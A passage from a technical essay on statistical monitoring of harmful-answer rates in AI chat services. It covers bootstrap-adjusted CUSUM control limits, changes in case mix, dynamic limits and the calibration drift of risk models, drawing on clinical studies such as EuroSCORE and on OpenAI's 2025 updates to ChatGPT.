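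2. Draw n cases from the baseline sample with replacement, keeping each case's features and outcome together. Some cases will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Refit the risk model to this resample and take the chart's scores from the refitted model.
4. With those scores, find two limits. The limit c₁ gives the target ARL if future cases are distributed like the resample, and c₂ gives it if they are distributed like the original sample. Record log c₁ − log c₂.
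5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 1,000. Let d be the 10% quantile of the recorded differences, the value that only a tenth of them fall below. Use c × exp(−d) as the control limit.

Each resample stands in for the operator's baseline sample. Someone who had only the resample would choose c₁, but would need c₂ for a chart that runs on cases like those in the original sample. The procedure assumes that the operator's own limit is likely to be wrong by an amount similar to the difference between c₁ and c₂. If a resample happens to contain too few harms, the refitted model expects too little harm, so c₂ is higher than c₁ and the recorded difference is negative. Negative differences raise the final limit. For instance, d = −0.2 raises it by 22%.

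Gandy and Kvaløy's written instructions give the 1 − α quantile, here the 90% quantile, but their mathematical definition requires the 10% quantile. Using the 90% quantile would normally lower the limit, so anyone programming the method should check which one they use.

In their simulations with normally distributed measurements, only about half of the charts with unadjusted limits reached the target ARL. With 50 baseline measurements and a target of 100, more than a fifth of these charts had an ARL below 50. After the adjustment, about 90% of the charts reached the target, as intended.

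Results were similar for linear regression. Gandy and Kvaløy also report similar results from simulations with logistic regression, but give no figures. For a chart of survival times, they aimed for a false-alarm probability of at most 10% over a fixed period. Unadjusted limits achieved this in about 60% of cases and adjusted limits in about 90%.

Jones and Steiner suggest a simpler version. The designer finds one limit for each resample, then chooses a value that keeps the ARL at or above the target in 95% of the resamples. With 100 deaths and a target of 1,000, this raises the limit from about 2.71 to 2.84. By interpolation between their other results, a chart with the higher limit would have a typical in-control ARL of about 1,160 and take about 116 patients instead of 110 to signal a doubling of the odds.

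This increase is probably too small if the scores come from an estimated model. Under the approximation for rare harms, accounting for the error in the scores would require a limit of about 3.5 for the same guarantee.

An example with heart patients also suggests a larger adjustment. Gandy and Kvaløy (2017) present *spcadjust*, software for the bootstrap, and apply it to a modified subset of the UK cardiac data. The baseline sample has 1,769 operations and a death rate of 6.1%, or about 108 deaths. For a target ARL of 10,000 and a 90% guarantee, the limit rises from 5.065 to 6.157, and the limit for the companion chart for detecting improvements rises from 4.469 to 6.271.

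The increase of 1.09 on the main chart is more than eight times the increase in Jones and Steiner's example, even though the two baselines contain similar numbers of deaths. Part of the difference comes from the much higher target, because false alarms are more sensitive to baseline error when the limit is high. Gandy and Kvaløy also recalculate the scores for each resample, which probably explains much of the rest.

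One surgeon's improvement chart crossed the unadjusted limit but not the adjusted one, so they did not count the crossing as a true signal. The surgeon may still have improved, but the baseline was too uncertain for the chart to establish it.

They used only 50 resamples to keep the example quick, and say that real applications need more. With 50 resamples, only five differences lie below the 10% quantile, so a second run could give a noticeably different limit. Does and colleagues suggest running the whole bootstrap about 100 times and averaging the limits. This could take a lot of computing for a model with many features and a sample of several million requests, but it would still cost far less than labelling more data.

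### What the higher limit costs

A higher limit delays the detection of real harm. Saleh and colleagues call this effect relatively small, and Gandy and Kvaløy found only a slight increase in the delay in their simulations. Both results come mainly from charts of continuous measurements, so they may not hold for rare harms.

Suppose a chat service has an estimated harm rate of 1 in 10,000, R = 2, and the operator wants an in-control ARL of 3.5 million requests with a 90% guarantee. One baseline in ten underestimates the rate by more than 1.28 standard errors. The table uses the approximation from the previous section to show how high the limit must be for the chart to reach its target despite an underestimate of that size, and how long the chart then takes to signal a doubling of harm if the estimate was correct.

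| Harms in baseline | Labelled requests | Control limit | Mean requests to signal a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500,000 | 7.0 | 161,000 |
| 100 | 1 million | 5.9 | 133,000 |
| 384 | 3.8 million | 5.1 | 112,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 4.8 | 106,000 |
| Rate known exactly | – | 4.5 | 97,000 |

With 100 harms in the baseline, the guarantee delays detection by about 36,000 requests, or 37%. A doubled harm rate adds one harmful answer per 10,000 requests, so about four extra harmful answers occur during the delay. With 50 baseline harms, about six occur. Most operators would probably accept this to avoid a high risk of frequent false alarms, unless a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

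By the same calculation, labelling another 2.8 million requests to increase the number of recorded harms from 100 to 384 would prevent about two harmful answers each time the rate doubled. That is a weak reason to label so many requests, although the extra data would also improve the estimates for individual topics and languages.

The guarantee protects the operator only against too many false alarms. If the estimated baseline is too high, raising the limit delays the signal further. With a true rate 10% below the estimate, the unadjusted chart takes about 130,000 requests to signal a doubling, and the chart with a limit of 5.9 takes about 190,000. An operator who worries more about missed harm than false alarms might prefer to keep the lower limit and investigate more often. The bootstrap is still useful then, because it can also estimate how short the ARL might be at a given limit. In one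 of the software's examples, a Shewhart chart with a nominal ARL of 370 had a guaranteed ARL of only 213, with 90% probability.

### Resampling real cases or simulating from the model

The procedure above is a nonparametric bootstrap, because it resamples the actual cases. A parametric bootstrap generates new data from the fitted model instead. For a harm chart, it would randomly simulate whether harm occurs for each request, using that request's estimated probability of harm.

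Gandy and Kvaløy compared the parametric and nonparametric approaches for charts that assume normally distributed measurements. When this assumption was correct, the two performed almost identically, though the nonparametric version was slightly worse for samples of 50. When the data followed a skewed distribution, the parametric version failed to meet its guarantee, while the nonparametric one did well, especially with 500 measurements. Gandy and Kvaløy recommend the nonparametric version for regression models, where the chosen formula is likely to be at least somewhat wrong. *The Effect of Estimation Error on Risk-Adjusted Survival Time CUSUM Chart Performance* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives the same advice for charts of patient survival time.

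The nonparametric bootstrap sets the limit using the harms that actually occurred in the sample. This allows for the formula's errors without correcting them, and only while future traffic has the same mix as that sample.

The bootstrap also works poorly for very rare harms. If a topic has only one harmful answer in the baseline, about 37% of resamples will omit it, and in those the refitted risk for that topic may fall to zero. A topic with no harmful answers will have none in any resample, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty around its estimated risk of zero. Both problems are reasons to combine small groups or use a prior estimate before resampling.

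Resampling single requests breaks up groups of harms from the same user and makes the baseline look more precise than it is. An operator could instead resample whole users with all their requests. According to Does and colleagues, there is little research on this kind of guarantee for data with dependence over time, so the operator would need to test the approach by simulation.

### Other tests and the limits of the guarantee

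Some researchers have looked for designs that are less sensitive to estimation error. Zhang (2015), in *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, calculates a new limit for each patient instead of using a constant one. Estimation error affected these charts less than charts with a constant limit in every scenario Zhang tested, but it still affected their false-alarm performance. The effect depended most on the baseline sample size, the overall adverse event rate and the target ARL, much as it does with a constant limit.

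In *On the Effect of Estimation Error for the Risk-Adjusted Charts*, Ali, Altaf and colleagues (2020) used a bootstrap to calculate ARLs for different possible baselines, with data on heart surgery and respiratory disease. They report that their modified charts were better at detecting small shifts. Raising the limit alone would make small shifts harder to detect, so their result does not show that a guaranteed limit avoids delaying detection.

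Adjusting for sample size also leaves other errors in place, such as those from using the wrong form of model. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* tested charts of cancer survival with a simulated 3,750 new patients a year and a target of a 5% false-alarm probability over five years. The charts had no bootstrap adjustment for estimation error or for the choice of model. When the model had the right form, estimation error alone gave an average probability of 5.7% and a median of 4.3%. The average rose to about 10% when the fitted model used a smooth curve for the risk of death, which in the simulation changed in steps with time since diagnosis. With this many patients, the choice of model affected false alarms far more than the limited sample did.

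The bootstrap also cannot account for changes after the baseline period, because every resample comes from the same old data. A higher limit leaves some margin for these changes, but the guarantee already depends on that margin to cover sampling error. In the example with 100 harms, the limit of 5.9 keeps the ARL on target as long as the true rate is no more than about 15% above the estimate. Nine baselines in ten meet this condition at the start, but only about two in three still meet it if the normal harm rate then drifts up by 10%.

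## Changes in case mix when the risk model stays correct

A chart's false-alarm rate can be wrong even when the risk model stays correct, because the control limit suits only the case mix for which the designer calculated it. If the mix becomes riskier, the running sum will reach the old limit by chance after fewer requests.

When harms are rare and the average risk doubles, harms arrive twice as often and harmless answers subtract twice as much on average, while each harm still adds the same amount. The sum therefore follows the same sort of path twice as fast. With R = 2 and a limit of 4.5, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 350 expected harms, whatever the mix. If the average risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the average interval between false alarms falls from about 3.5 million requests to 1.75 million. The chart also needs only half as many requests to detect a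 real deterioration.

### How much the mix matters in the cardiac data

*The impact of varying patient populations* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect with five case mixes drawn from the cardiac data: the patients of the first two years, the lower-risk half, the higher-risk half, and the patients of two individual surgeons. For each mix, the paper simulated 10,000 run lengths with an upper limit of 4.5. The in-control ARL was about 7,400 patients for the full mix, 12,324 for the lower-risk half and 4,989 for the higher-risk half. A surgeon who took only the higher-risk patients would get false alarms about two and a half times as often as one who took only the lower-risk patients, even if both performed as the model predicted. The standard error of these averages is about 1%, so chance can't explain the difference.

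Wittenberg replaced the recorded Parsonnet scores with two probability distributions, the continuous beta and the beta-binomial, which can represent case mixes that no hospital has recorded. A beta-binomial score is the number of successes in 71 trials, where the success probability is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The score is a whole number from 0 to 71, with an average of 71α/(α + β). For the baseline patients, α = 0.59 and β = 4.12, so the average is 8.9. The beta-binomial lacks the gaps and spikes of the real scores, but its ARLs differed from theirs by only about 3%.

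Wittenberg then set the limit to give an ARL of 7,500 for the baseline mix and calculated the ARL for 102,771 other combinations of α and β. In some cases the expected number of false alarms almost doubled. The ARL depended much more on the average score than on the shape of the distribution, and it hardly changed when α and β changed together so that the average stayed the same. Charts tuned to small deteriorations were more sensitive to the mix than charts tuned to large ones.

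The hospital's case mix was fairly stable over time. With the same limit, the case mixes of individual years from 1994 to 1998 gave ARLs between about 6,700 and 8,000, while those of individual surgeons gave ARLs from 6,063 to 10,759. Using one limit for all surgeons would therefore have been a bigger problem than keeping the same limit for five years. Using one limit for several AI products with different users would be the same mistake.

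Wittenberg also shows simulated charts in which the mix changes at patient 201. In one, patients become much riskier and the chart falsely signals a deterioration at patient 349. In another, patients become much safer while the odds of death double, and the chart never signals. These single runs make the danger look greater than it is. With the riskier mix, the in-control ARL is 4,342, so the chance of a false alarm within 149 patients is only about 3%, compared with 2% under the old mix. With the safer mix, Wittenberg's figures imply that the chart would take about 340 patients on average to signal, compared with 209 if the mix had not changed, so it would still signal, but usually late.

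### Counting run lengths in expected harms

A simple response is to keep the limit but aim for one false alarm per 350 expected harms instead of one per 3.5 million requests. The operator counts expected harms by adding up the modelled probabilities as requests arrive. For rare harms, this target holds under any case mix without recalculation. Albers already measures run lengths in harms, though in actual rather than expected ones.

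The unit works less well when harms are common. The table converts three of Wittenberg's ARLs into expected deaths, using the average risk the cardiac model gives for each mix. The conversion is a new calculation, not one of Wittenberg's results.

| Case mix | Average expected risk | In-control ARL in patients | In-control ARL in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial low-risk | 3.2% | 12,434 | 400 |
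| Baseline period | 6.4% | 7,500 | 480 |
| Artificial high-risk | 13.6% | 4,342 | 590 |

The longest ARL is almost three times the shortest when measured in patients, but only about one and a half times the shortest when measured in expected deaths. The order is also reversed, because a death adds less to the sum when the patient was likely to die anyway. Harmful answers from a chat service are probably so rare that this difference in what each one adds would hardly matter.

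A reason to prefer the new unit is that holding false alarms per patient constant lets more deaths occur before the chart signals when patients are at higher risk. To keep the ARL at 7,500 patients for every mix, Wittenberg had to lower the limit to 4.06 for the low-risk patients and raise it to 5.07 for the high-risk ones. The low-risk chart then took 296 patients to signal a doubling of the odds, and the high-risk chart took 142. The high-risk chart signaled after fewer patients, but the model predicts about 19 deaths among those 142 patients and only about 10 among the 296 low-risk patients.

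An operator whose staff can investigate only one alarm a month may still need a limit based on time. Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues (2023), in *Inspecting the quality of care*, set limits this way for 71 Dutch hospitals and note that each hospital needs its own because monthly patient numbers differ. A chat service using such a limit would have to raise it as traffic grew, even if the case mix stayed the same.

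### Limits that follow the mix

If the operator wants a constant false-alarm rate per request, the limit has to change with the mix. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, recalculate the limit for each hospital. They simulate many in-control years with risks drawn from the hospital's previous patients, record the highest value of the sum in each year, and choose the limit that only 5% of these values exceed. Riskier mixes and larger hospitals get higher limits. But the limit still reflects last year's patients, so it was probably too low for one hospital in their Bavarian data that treated many more patients in 2017 than in 2016.

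Zhang and Woodall (2015), in *Dynamic probability control limits for risk-adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts*, go further and calculate a new limit for every patient. The designer chooses a small probability α (unrelated to the α of the beta distribution), and each limit hₜ has to satisfy

P(Xₜ > hₜ | no earlier signal) = α

when the process is in control. Run lengths then follow an approximately geometric distribution with a mean of 1/α. For a chat service the algorithm would be:

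1. Start a large number of simulated charts at zero.
2. When a request arrives, take its expected probability of harm, p, from the risk model. On each simulated chart, generate a harmful answer with probability p and a harmless one otherwise, and update the sum with the usual score.
3. Set the limit so that a share α of the simulated sums lie above it.
4. Update the real chart with the real outcome, and signal if its sum is above the limit.
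5. Discard the simulated charts that are above the limit, replace them with random copies of the remaining ones, and return to step 2 for the next request.

Discarding the charts in step 5 leaves only paths that have not yet signalled, as the definition requires. The limit depends on the risks of the requests received so far, so the designer doesn't have to predict the future mix. The real outcomes don't affect it, so a run of harmful answers can't raise the limit and delay a signal.

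*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) tested a generalized version of this chart. With correct probabilities and α = 0.005, the ARL should have been 200, but it ranged from 205 to 234 across eight settings. Franck and colleagues attribute the difference to the discreteness of yes-or-no outcomes.

Aminnayeri and Sogandi (2016), in *A Risk-Adjusted Self-Starting Bernoulli CUSUM Control Chart with Dynamic Probability Control Limits*, combined the limits with a risk model re-estimated as patients arrived. With a target ARL of 1,000, the average ARLs were between 939 and 992 for low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike. The study is weak evidence, though, because it also reports that adding 0.001 to the log odds of death, which raises the odds by only 0.1%, cut a run length from about 190 to 51. That is hard to believe unless they measured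 the shift in some unstated unit.

The simulation is hard to run for very rare harms. For an ARL of 3.5 million requests, α is about 0.0000003, and the operator would need tens of millions of simulated charts to have even ten above the limit. Processing several cases at once, as Franck and colleagues' chart can, may reduce that number. If the operator labels 100,000 requests a day and updates the chart every hour, each update covers about 4,200 requests and α rises to about 1 in 840. Simulating 100,000 charts then leaves about 120 above the limit. However, a signal may come up to an hour late.

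Zhang and Woodall's later paper, *Reduction of the Effect of Estimation Error on In-control Performance* (2017), confirms Zhang's finding that estimation error has less effect with dynamic limits, though some effect remains. With dynamic limits, the standard deviation of the in-control run length was also substantially lower and varied less. One likely reason is that the designer no longer has to estimate the case mix. The risk model is still estimated from a finite sample, however, and dynamic limits, unlike bootstrap limits, don't allow for the error in that estimate.

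### A service that gains high-risk users overnight

The risk model generates the harms in the simulated charts, so the limits are correct only if the modelled risks are correct. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) makes a similar point about earlier dynamic limits, which required known parameters for the period before any change.

Suppose the operator labels 100,000 requests a day, with an average risk of 1 in 10,000, and the chart has a limit of 4.5. The chart gives a false alarm about every 35 days. Overnight, a new group of users starts sending a fifth of the requests, and the model estimates the risk of their requests at 10 in 10,000. The expected number of harms rises from 10 a day to 28. If the modelled risks are right, the old limit now gives a false alarm every 12 or 13 days. Dynamic limits would gradually rise to about 5.5 and bring the time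 between false alarms back to about 35 days.

The table shows what happens when the model is right about the new users and when it is wrong. It uses the approximation for rare harms and assumes the dynamic limit stays at 5.5.

| True risk of new users' requests | Requests to a false alarm, old limit | Requests to a false alarm, dynamic limit | Requests to signal a doubling, old limit | Requests to signal a doubling, dynamic limit |
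|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 10,000, as modelled | 1.3 million | 3.5 million | 35,000 | 44,000 |
| 15 in 10,000 | 160,000 | 250,000 | 17,000 | 21,000 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 59 million | 480 million | 210,000 | 360,000 |

If the true risk is 15 in 10,000, the dynamic limit gives a false alarm every two and a half days, which is hardly better than the old limit and 14 times as often as intended. If the true risk is 5 in 10,000, the dynamic limit delays detection. The model overestimates the risk of the new traffic, so the simulated sums rise too high and the limit rises with them. A real doubling of harm then takes 360,000 requests to detect, compared with 210,000 under the old limit and about 60,000 with correct risks and a suitable limit.

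The model may also fail to distinguish the new users from the others. If it gives their requests the ordinary risk of 1 in 10,000 when the true risk is 10 in 10,000, the expected mix stays the same, so the dynamic limit doesn't change. The chart then gives a false alarm after about 45,000 requests, or less than half a day.

Franck and colleagues deliberately created this situation with an image classifier that estimates the probability that a picture shows a vehicle rather than an animal. They left birds and aeroplanes out of both the training data and the data used to adjust the probabilities. During monitoring, the chart with dynamic limits did not signal for 3,500 pictures without flying objects. Birds and aeroplanes then began to make up half of the pictures, and the chart signalled at the 33rd picture after the change. Franck and colleagues wanted this signal because it showed that the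 probabilities were no longer reliable, but an operator who reads every signal as a deterioration of the AI system would have been wrong. The change was unusually abrupt, and they expect slower detection when new kinds of object appear only occasionally.

### Charting the mix itself

Loke and Gan (2012), in *Joint monitoring scheme for clinical failures and predisposed risks*, proposed monitoring patients' risks alongside their outcomes. Wittenberg recommends either this or dynamic limits. For a chat service, a chart of the average modelled risk needs no labels, because the model calculates each risk when the request arrives. In the overnight example, the average rises from 1 to 2.8 in 10,000. A few hundred requests could be enough to show the rise, whereas even at the higher rate only about one request in 3,600 gets a harmful answer.

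The average modelled risk would not change if the model wrongly gave the new users' requests the same risk as ordinary ones. So the operator also needs to track the features themselves, such as the shares of traffic from each product, language and topic, and the share of requests unlike any in the baseline period.

When the mix and the outcomes change together, the operator can chart the established users separately. In the example, they still send 80,000 of the labelled requests each day. If harm has doubled among them too, a chart with a limit of 4.5 would signal after about 97,000 of their requests, or a little over a day. The arrival of the new users could not explain that signal.

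## How a risk model goes out of date

A separate chart for established users works only while the model estimates their risks accurately. Medical researchers have followed some models for about a decade and measured how quickly they go out of date. There is much less evidence for AI services, but it suggests that their baselines can become outdated within weeks.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of harms that occurred divided by the sum of the modelled probabilities. It estimates k, but an estimate based on 100 harms can be off by about 20% in either direction. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite rules of thumb that set a minimum of 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome.

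A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out. Statisticians therefore also fit a second logistic regression to the new data:

log odds of harm = a + b × (log odds that the risk model gives)

The number b is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the model spreads its predictions correctly between low-risk and high-risk cases. If the slope is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients of whom only 75% have the outcome, and a risk near 0% for patients of whom 25% do.

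The calibration intercept, a, is easiest to interpret when b is fixed at 1, and many papers then call it calibration-in-the-large. An intercept of zero means the overall level of predicted harm is right, and a negative intercept means the model predicts too much harm. For rare harms, the intercept is almost exactly the natural logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio, so an intercept of −0.2 means about 18% fewer harms than expected.

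If the regression estimates the intercept a and the slope b together, the intercept describes a case with a modelled risk of 50% (log odds of zero). Hardly any requests to a chat service are that risky. With a = 0 and b = 0.9, the intercept looks perfect, but a request with a modelled risk of 1 in 10,000 has a true risk of 2.5 in 10,000. An operator with rare harms should therefore fix the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept.

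Papers on risk models often emphasize discrimination, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), or c-statistic. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case with harm had a higher modelled risk than a randomly chosen case without it. The AUC is a poor measure of staleness. If the true risk of every case halves, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the model now predicts twice as much harm as occurs. The AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model, if cases become more alike and so harder to rank.

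### Four kinds of change

Suppose an operator labels 900,000 everyday requests with a modelled risk of 1 in 10,000 and 100,000 medical requests with a modelled risk of 9 in 10,000, which gives 90 expected harms in each group. The table shows the effect on calibration of a change in case mix and of one example of each way the model can go out of date.

| What changes | Observed/expected, everyday | Observed/expected, medical | Observed/expected, all | Slope |
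|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix: medical requests double to 20% of traffic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Level: every risk falls by 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Feature weights: the medical risk halves | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| New cases: a new tool brings 50,000 extra requests with a risk of 10 in 10,000, which the model takes for everyday ones | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.82 |
| Labels: a new grader wrongly marks a further 0.5 in 10,000 answers as harmful | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.84 |

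The change in case mix raises the average risk from 1.8 to 2.6 in 10,000, but the model predicts the additional harms, so calibration stays perfect. This holds only if the model has the right form.

A shift in level multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every case. For example, the model in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* had a calibration intercept of 0.283 and a calibration slope of 0.994 on more recent patients. The odds of the outcome were about a third higher than predicted, but the spread between low-risk and high-risk patients was still right.

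When the feature weights shift, the model becomes wrong for only some groups. The slope may change, as it does in the table, but it can stay near 1 if some risky features become safer while others become more dangerous. Comparing observed and expected harms for each feature is a more reliable way to detect the shift. The weights can also shift because the system records a feature differently. If a new topic classifier labels veterinary questions as medical, "medical" no longer means what it meant in the baseline data, and its old weight will be wrong even if every question is as risky as before.

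New kinds of case cause errors that grow with their share of the traffic. These errors can be large because the baseline data contain no information about such cases. Van Calster and colleagues give a medical example, a model of deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The observed-to-expected ratio averaged 0.65, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. Before seeing any outcomes, a hospital could not have known whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or just over half as many.

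A change in labelling alters the count of harms without changing the answers. The new grader in the table wrongly labels one more harmless answer as harmful in every 20,000 answers, but harmful answers are so rare that these mistakes raise the recorded total by 28%. They affect the safest group most because it has the most harmless answers for each harmful one. A grader that misses fewer harms raises recorded harm by the same proportion in every group, exactly as a shift in level does. If it catches 90% of harmful answers where the old one caught 60%, recorded harm rises by half.

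The last two rows of the table are almost identical. With about 90 expected harms per group, chance moves each ratio by about 10%, so the operator could not use calibration alone to tell a dangerous new tool from a grader that marks slightly too many answers as harmful. The operator could look separately at the requests that used the tool, or have the new grader mark a sample of old answers. If the new grader finds more harm in those answers than the old grader did, at least part of the rise comes from the labels.

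### Why better care makes old models overestimate risk

The best-known clinical case is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The observed-to-expected ratio therefore fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that checked only discrimination would have missed the problem.

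The model's coefficients reflect the survival rates of the patients used to fit it. As anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improve, patients with a given score become less likely to die, but their predicted risk stays the same. Better care may also raise the average predicted risk, because surgeons become willing to operate on sicker patients. By the end of the period, the average predicted risk had risen 36% while the crude death rate had fallen 32%, so a patient with a given score was only about half as likely to die as at the start.

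This calculation assumes that hospitals recorded risk factors in the same way throughout. Van Calster and colleagues point out that introducing a model can itself improve the recording of the features it uses. If hospitals began to record more of their patients' illnesses, some of the rise in expected risk came from more complete records.

Overestimating risk by this much can hide later harm. In *A Comparison of Internal Versus External Risk-Adjustment for Monitoring Clinical Outcomes* (2011), Koetsier, de Keizer and Peek used moving-average charts to monitor a simulated intensive care unit whose patients had half the odds of death that the model predicted. A year after the patients' odds of death rose by 50%, none of the charts had signalled the rise and 97% had wrongly signalled an improvement.

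Risk model coefficients changed in heart surgery too. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let them vary over time. The effect of an urgent operation stayed fairly stable, but poor left ventricular function and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the static model estimated. Correcting only the overall level of predicted risk would have left the model overestimating risk for those patients.

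EuroSCORE II was published in 2012 to replace the original EuroSCORE, mainly because the original had drifted. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, tested the new model on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. The ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods, partly by chance, since an average quarter had only 103 deaths. The calibration slope stayed around 1. Planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total, a large change in case mix, but the model's performance did not change substantially. It therefore overestimated risk in the Netherlands from the start of the period, and the model's age was probably not the main reason.

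Elsewhere the same model predicted too few deaths instead of too many. At a Latin American heart surgery centre 2,600 metres above sea level, *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found about two and a half times as many deaths as expected among 1,486 operations. The yearly ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 1.89 to 4.33 between 2019 and 2025, with no significant trend. A ratio far from 1 may only mean that the model comes from a different population. To show that a model has gone out of date, an operator needs a ratio that changes over time in the same population.

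### Level or weights

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) found that both the level and the weights drifted. They fitted seven models to admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Davis and colleagues linked this fall to the models' growing overprediction, and linked changes in the feature weights to the divergence between the models. Overprediction grew for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network, which can learn curves and interactions without having them specified in advance.

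Davis (2017) found in a related thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, that these flexible methods were also less affected by changes in case mix when predicting deaths. This is likely because they fit the baseline data more closely across the whole range of risks, so a new mix exposes fewer hidden errors. But they need more data to do this, and an AI operator with 100 labelled harms may not have enough.

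Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, tested the features one by one in 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. The strength of the association with death changed over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics. Much of this came from changes in the patients and in the participating hospitals, whose number fell from 29 to 15. After adjustment for both, only six of the 22 associations still changed.

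Despite these changes, the weights in a model with 37 of the characteristics held up surprisingly well. Liberski and colleagues fitted the model to earlier admissions and tested it on later ones four times, and the slopes were between 0.99 and 1.19. But the overall level of predicted risk drifted away from the actual death rate. In the last period, from late 2016 to early 2020, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die and 40.5% did, a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.91. Liberski and colleagues suggest that the changes in separate features partly offset one another. If so, the slopes are reassuring about patients as a whole but are little guide to how well the model fits any one group.

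In the same data, one uncertain outcome code could determine whether the model appears to predict too many deaths or too few. Nobody could confirm what the code meant for 921 admissions. Liberski and colleagues reasonably counted these patients as survivors, because other fields recorded that they had improved. But 756 of them fall in the last period, and leaving them out would raise its death rate from 40.5% to 47.6%. That is above the predicted 44.4%, although the prediction would also change without them.

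*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (Lam, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the largest sample, about 2.18 million respondents to a US telephone survey. Its model, fitted to 2016 data and then left unchanged, predicted whether a person had severe tooth loss, meaning six or more teeth lost. The observed-to-expected ratio fell from 1.01 in 2016 to 0.79 in 2024, while the AUC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850. The rate of severe tooth loss fell from 20.2% to 16.3%, but the model's predicted rate, inferred from these figures, was still about 20%.

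On a different survey, in which examiners counted the teeth, the model's ratio was 1.35. The examiners left out wisdom teeth, which should have lowered the count of missing teeth, so people may underreport tooth loss when asked. The two surveys also covered different populations and did not record all the same features, so how tooth loss was measured may explain only part of the gap.

These histories give a rough rate of clinical drift. EuroSCORE's ratio fell by about 7% a year and the tooth-loss model's by about 3%. At those rates, a baseline that starts out right is 10% too high after 1.5 to 3.5 years.

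Models can go out of date faster once they are in daily use. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, including one that predicted sepsis and one that used medical images. Nobody retrained them or changed their settings. Their calibration slopes were all close to 1 before deployment, but fell to between 0.86 and 0.95 in the first six months and to between 0.69 and 0.89 after that. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the first six months.

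The decline was only weakly associated with changes in patient demographics. It was much more closely associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the system made its prediction. These associations come from four systems in one organization, so they don't prove that missing data caused the decline. But an AI operator can easily monitor for missing inputs, because a missing language tag or a failed topic classification is visible as soon as a request arrives, long before anyone has labelled the answer.

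### How quickly an AI service changes

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the update with the 15 August version, using real traffic. OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% less frequent both in difficult mental health conversations and in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% less frequent where users showed emotional reliance on the AI.

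A risk model that was exactly right for these topics in August would have had an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.20 and 0.35 seven weeks later, if nothing else had changed. EuroSCORE's ratio took about ten years to fall by half.

For a chart that covers all topics, this is mainly a change in feature weights. The weights for the three sensitive topics would need to fall by 1.0 to 1.6 on the log-odds scale, but nothing in the figures supports changing the weights for coding or cookery.

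The October figures suggest that predicting the new baseline from tests made before a release can be inaccurate. On OpenAI's set of difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that met its standard rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, compared with 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 94% in the test and about 80% in traffic, and for self-harm by 61% and 65%. The direction of change was the same in tests and traffic each time, but a baseline set from the mental health test would be only about a third of the failure rate in real traffic. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

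Changes to the product around a chat model can matter as much to a risk model as a new chat model does. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that may switch to a different model mid-chat when the subject becomes sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message. If the system works, it makes the riskiest requests safer and leaves the rest alone, so an old risk model's predictions become too extreme and its calibration slope falls below 1. In medicine, similarly, Van Calster and colleagues note that if doctors act on a model's warnings and save patients, the model's predictions for those patients stop being accurate.

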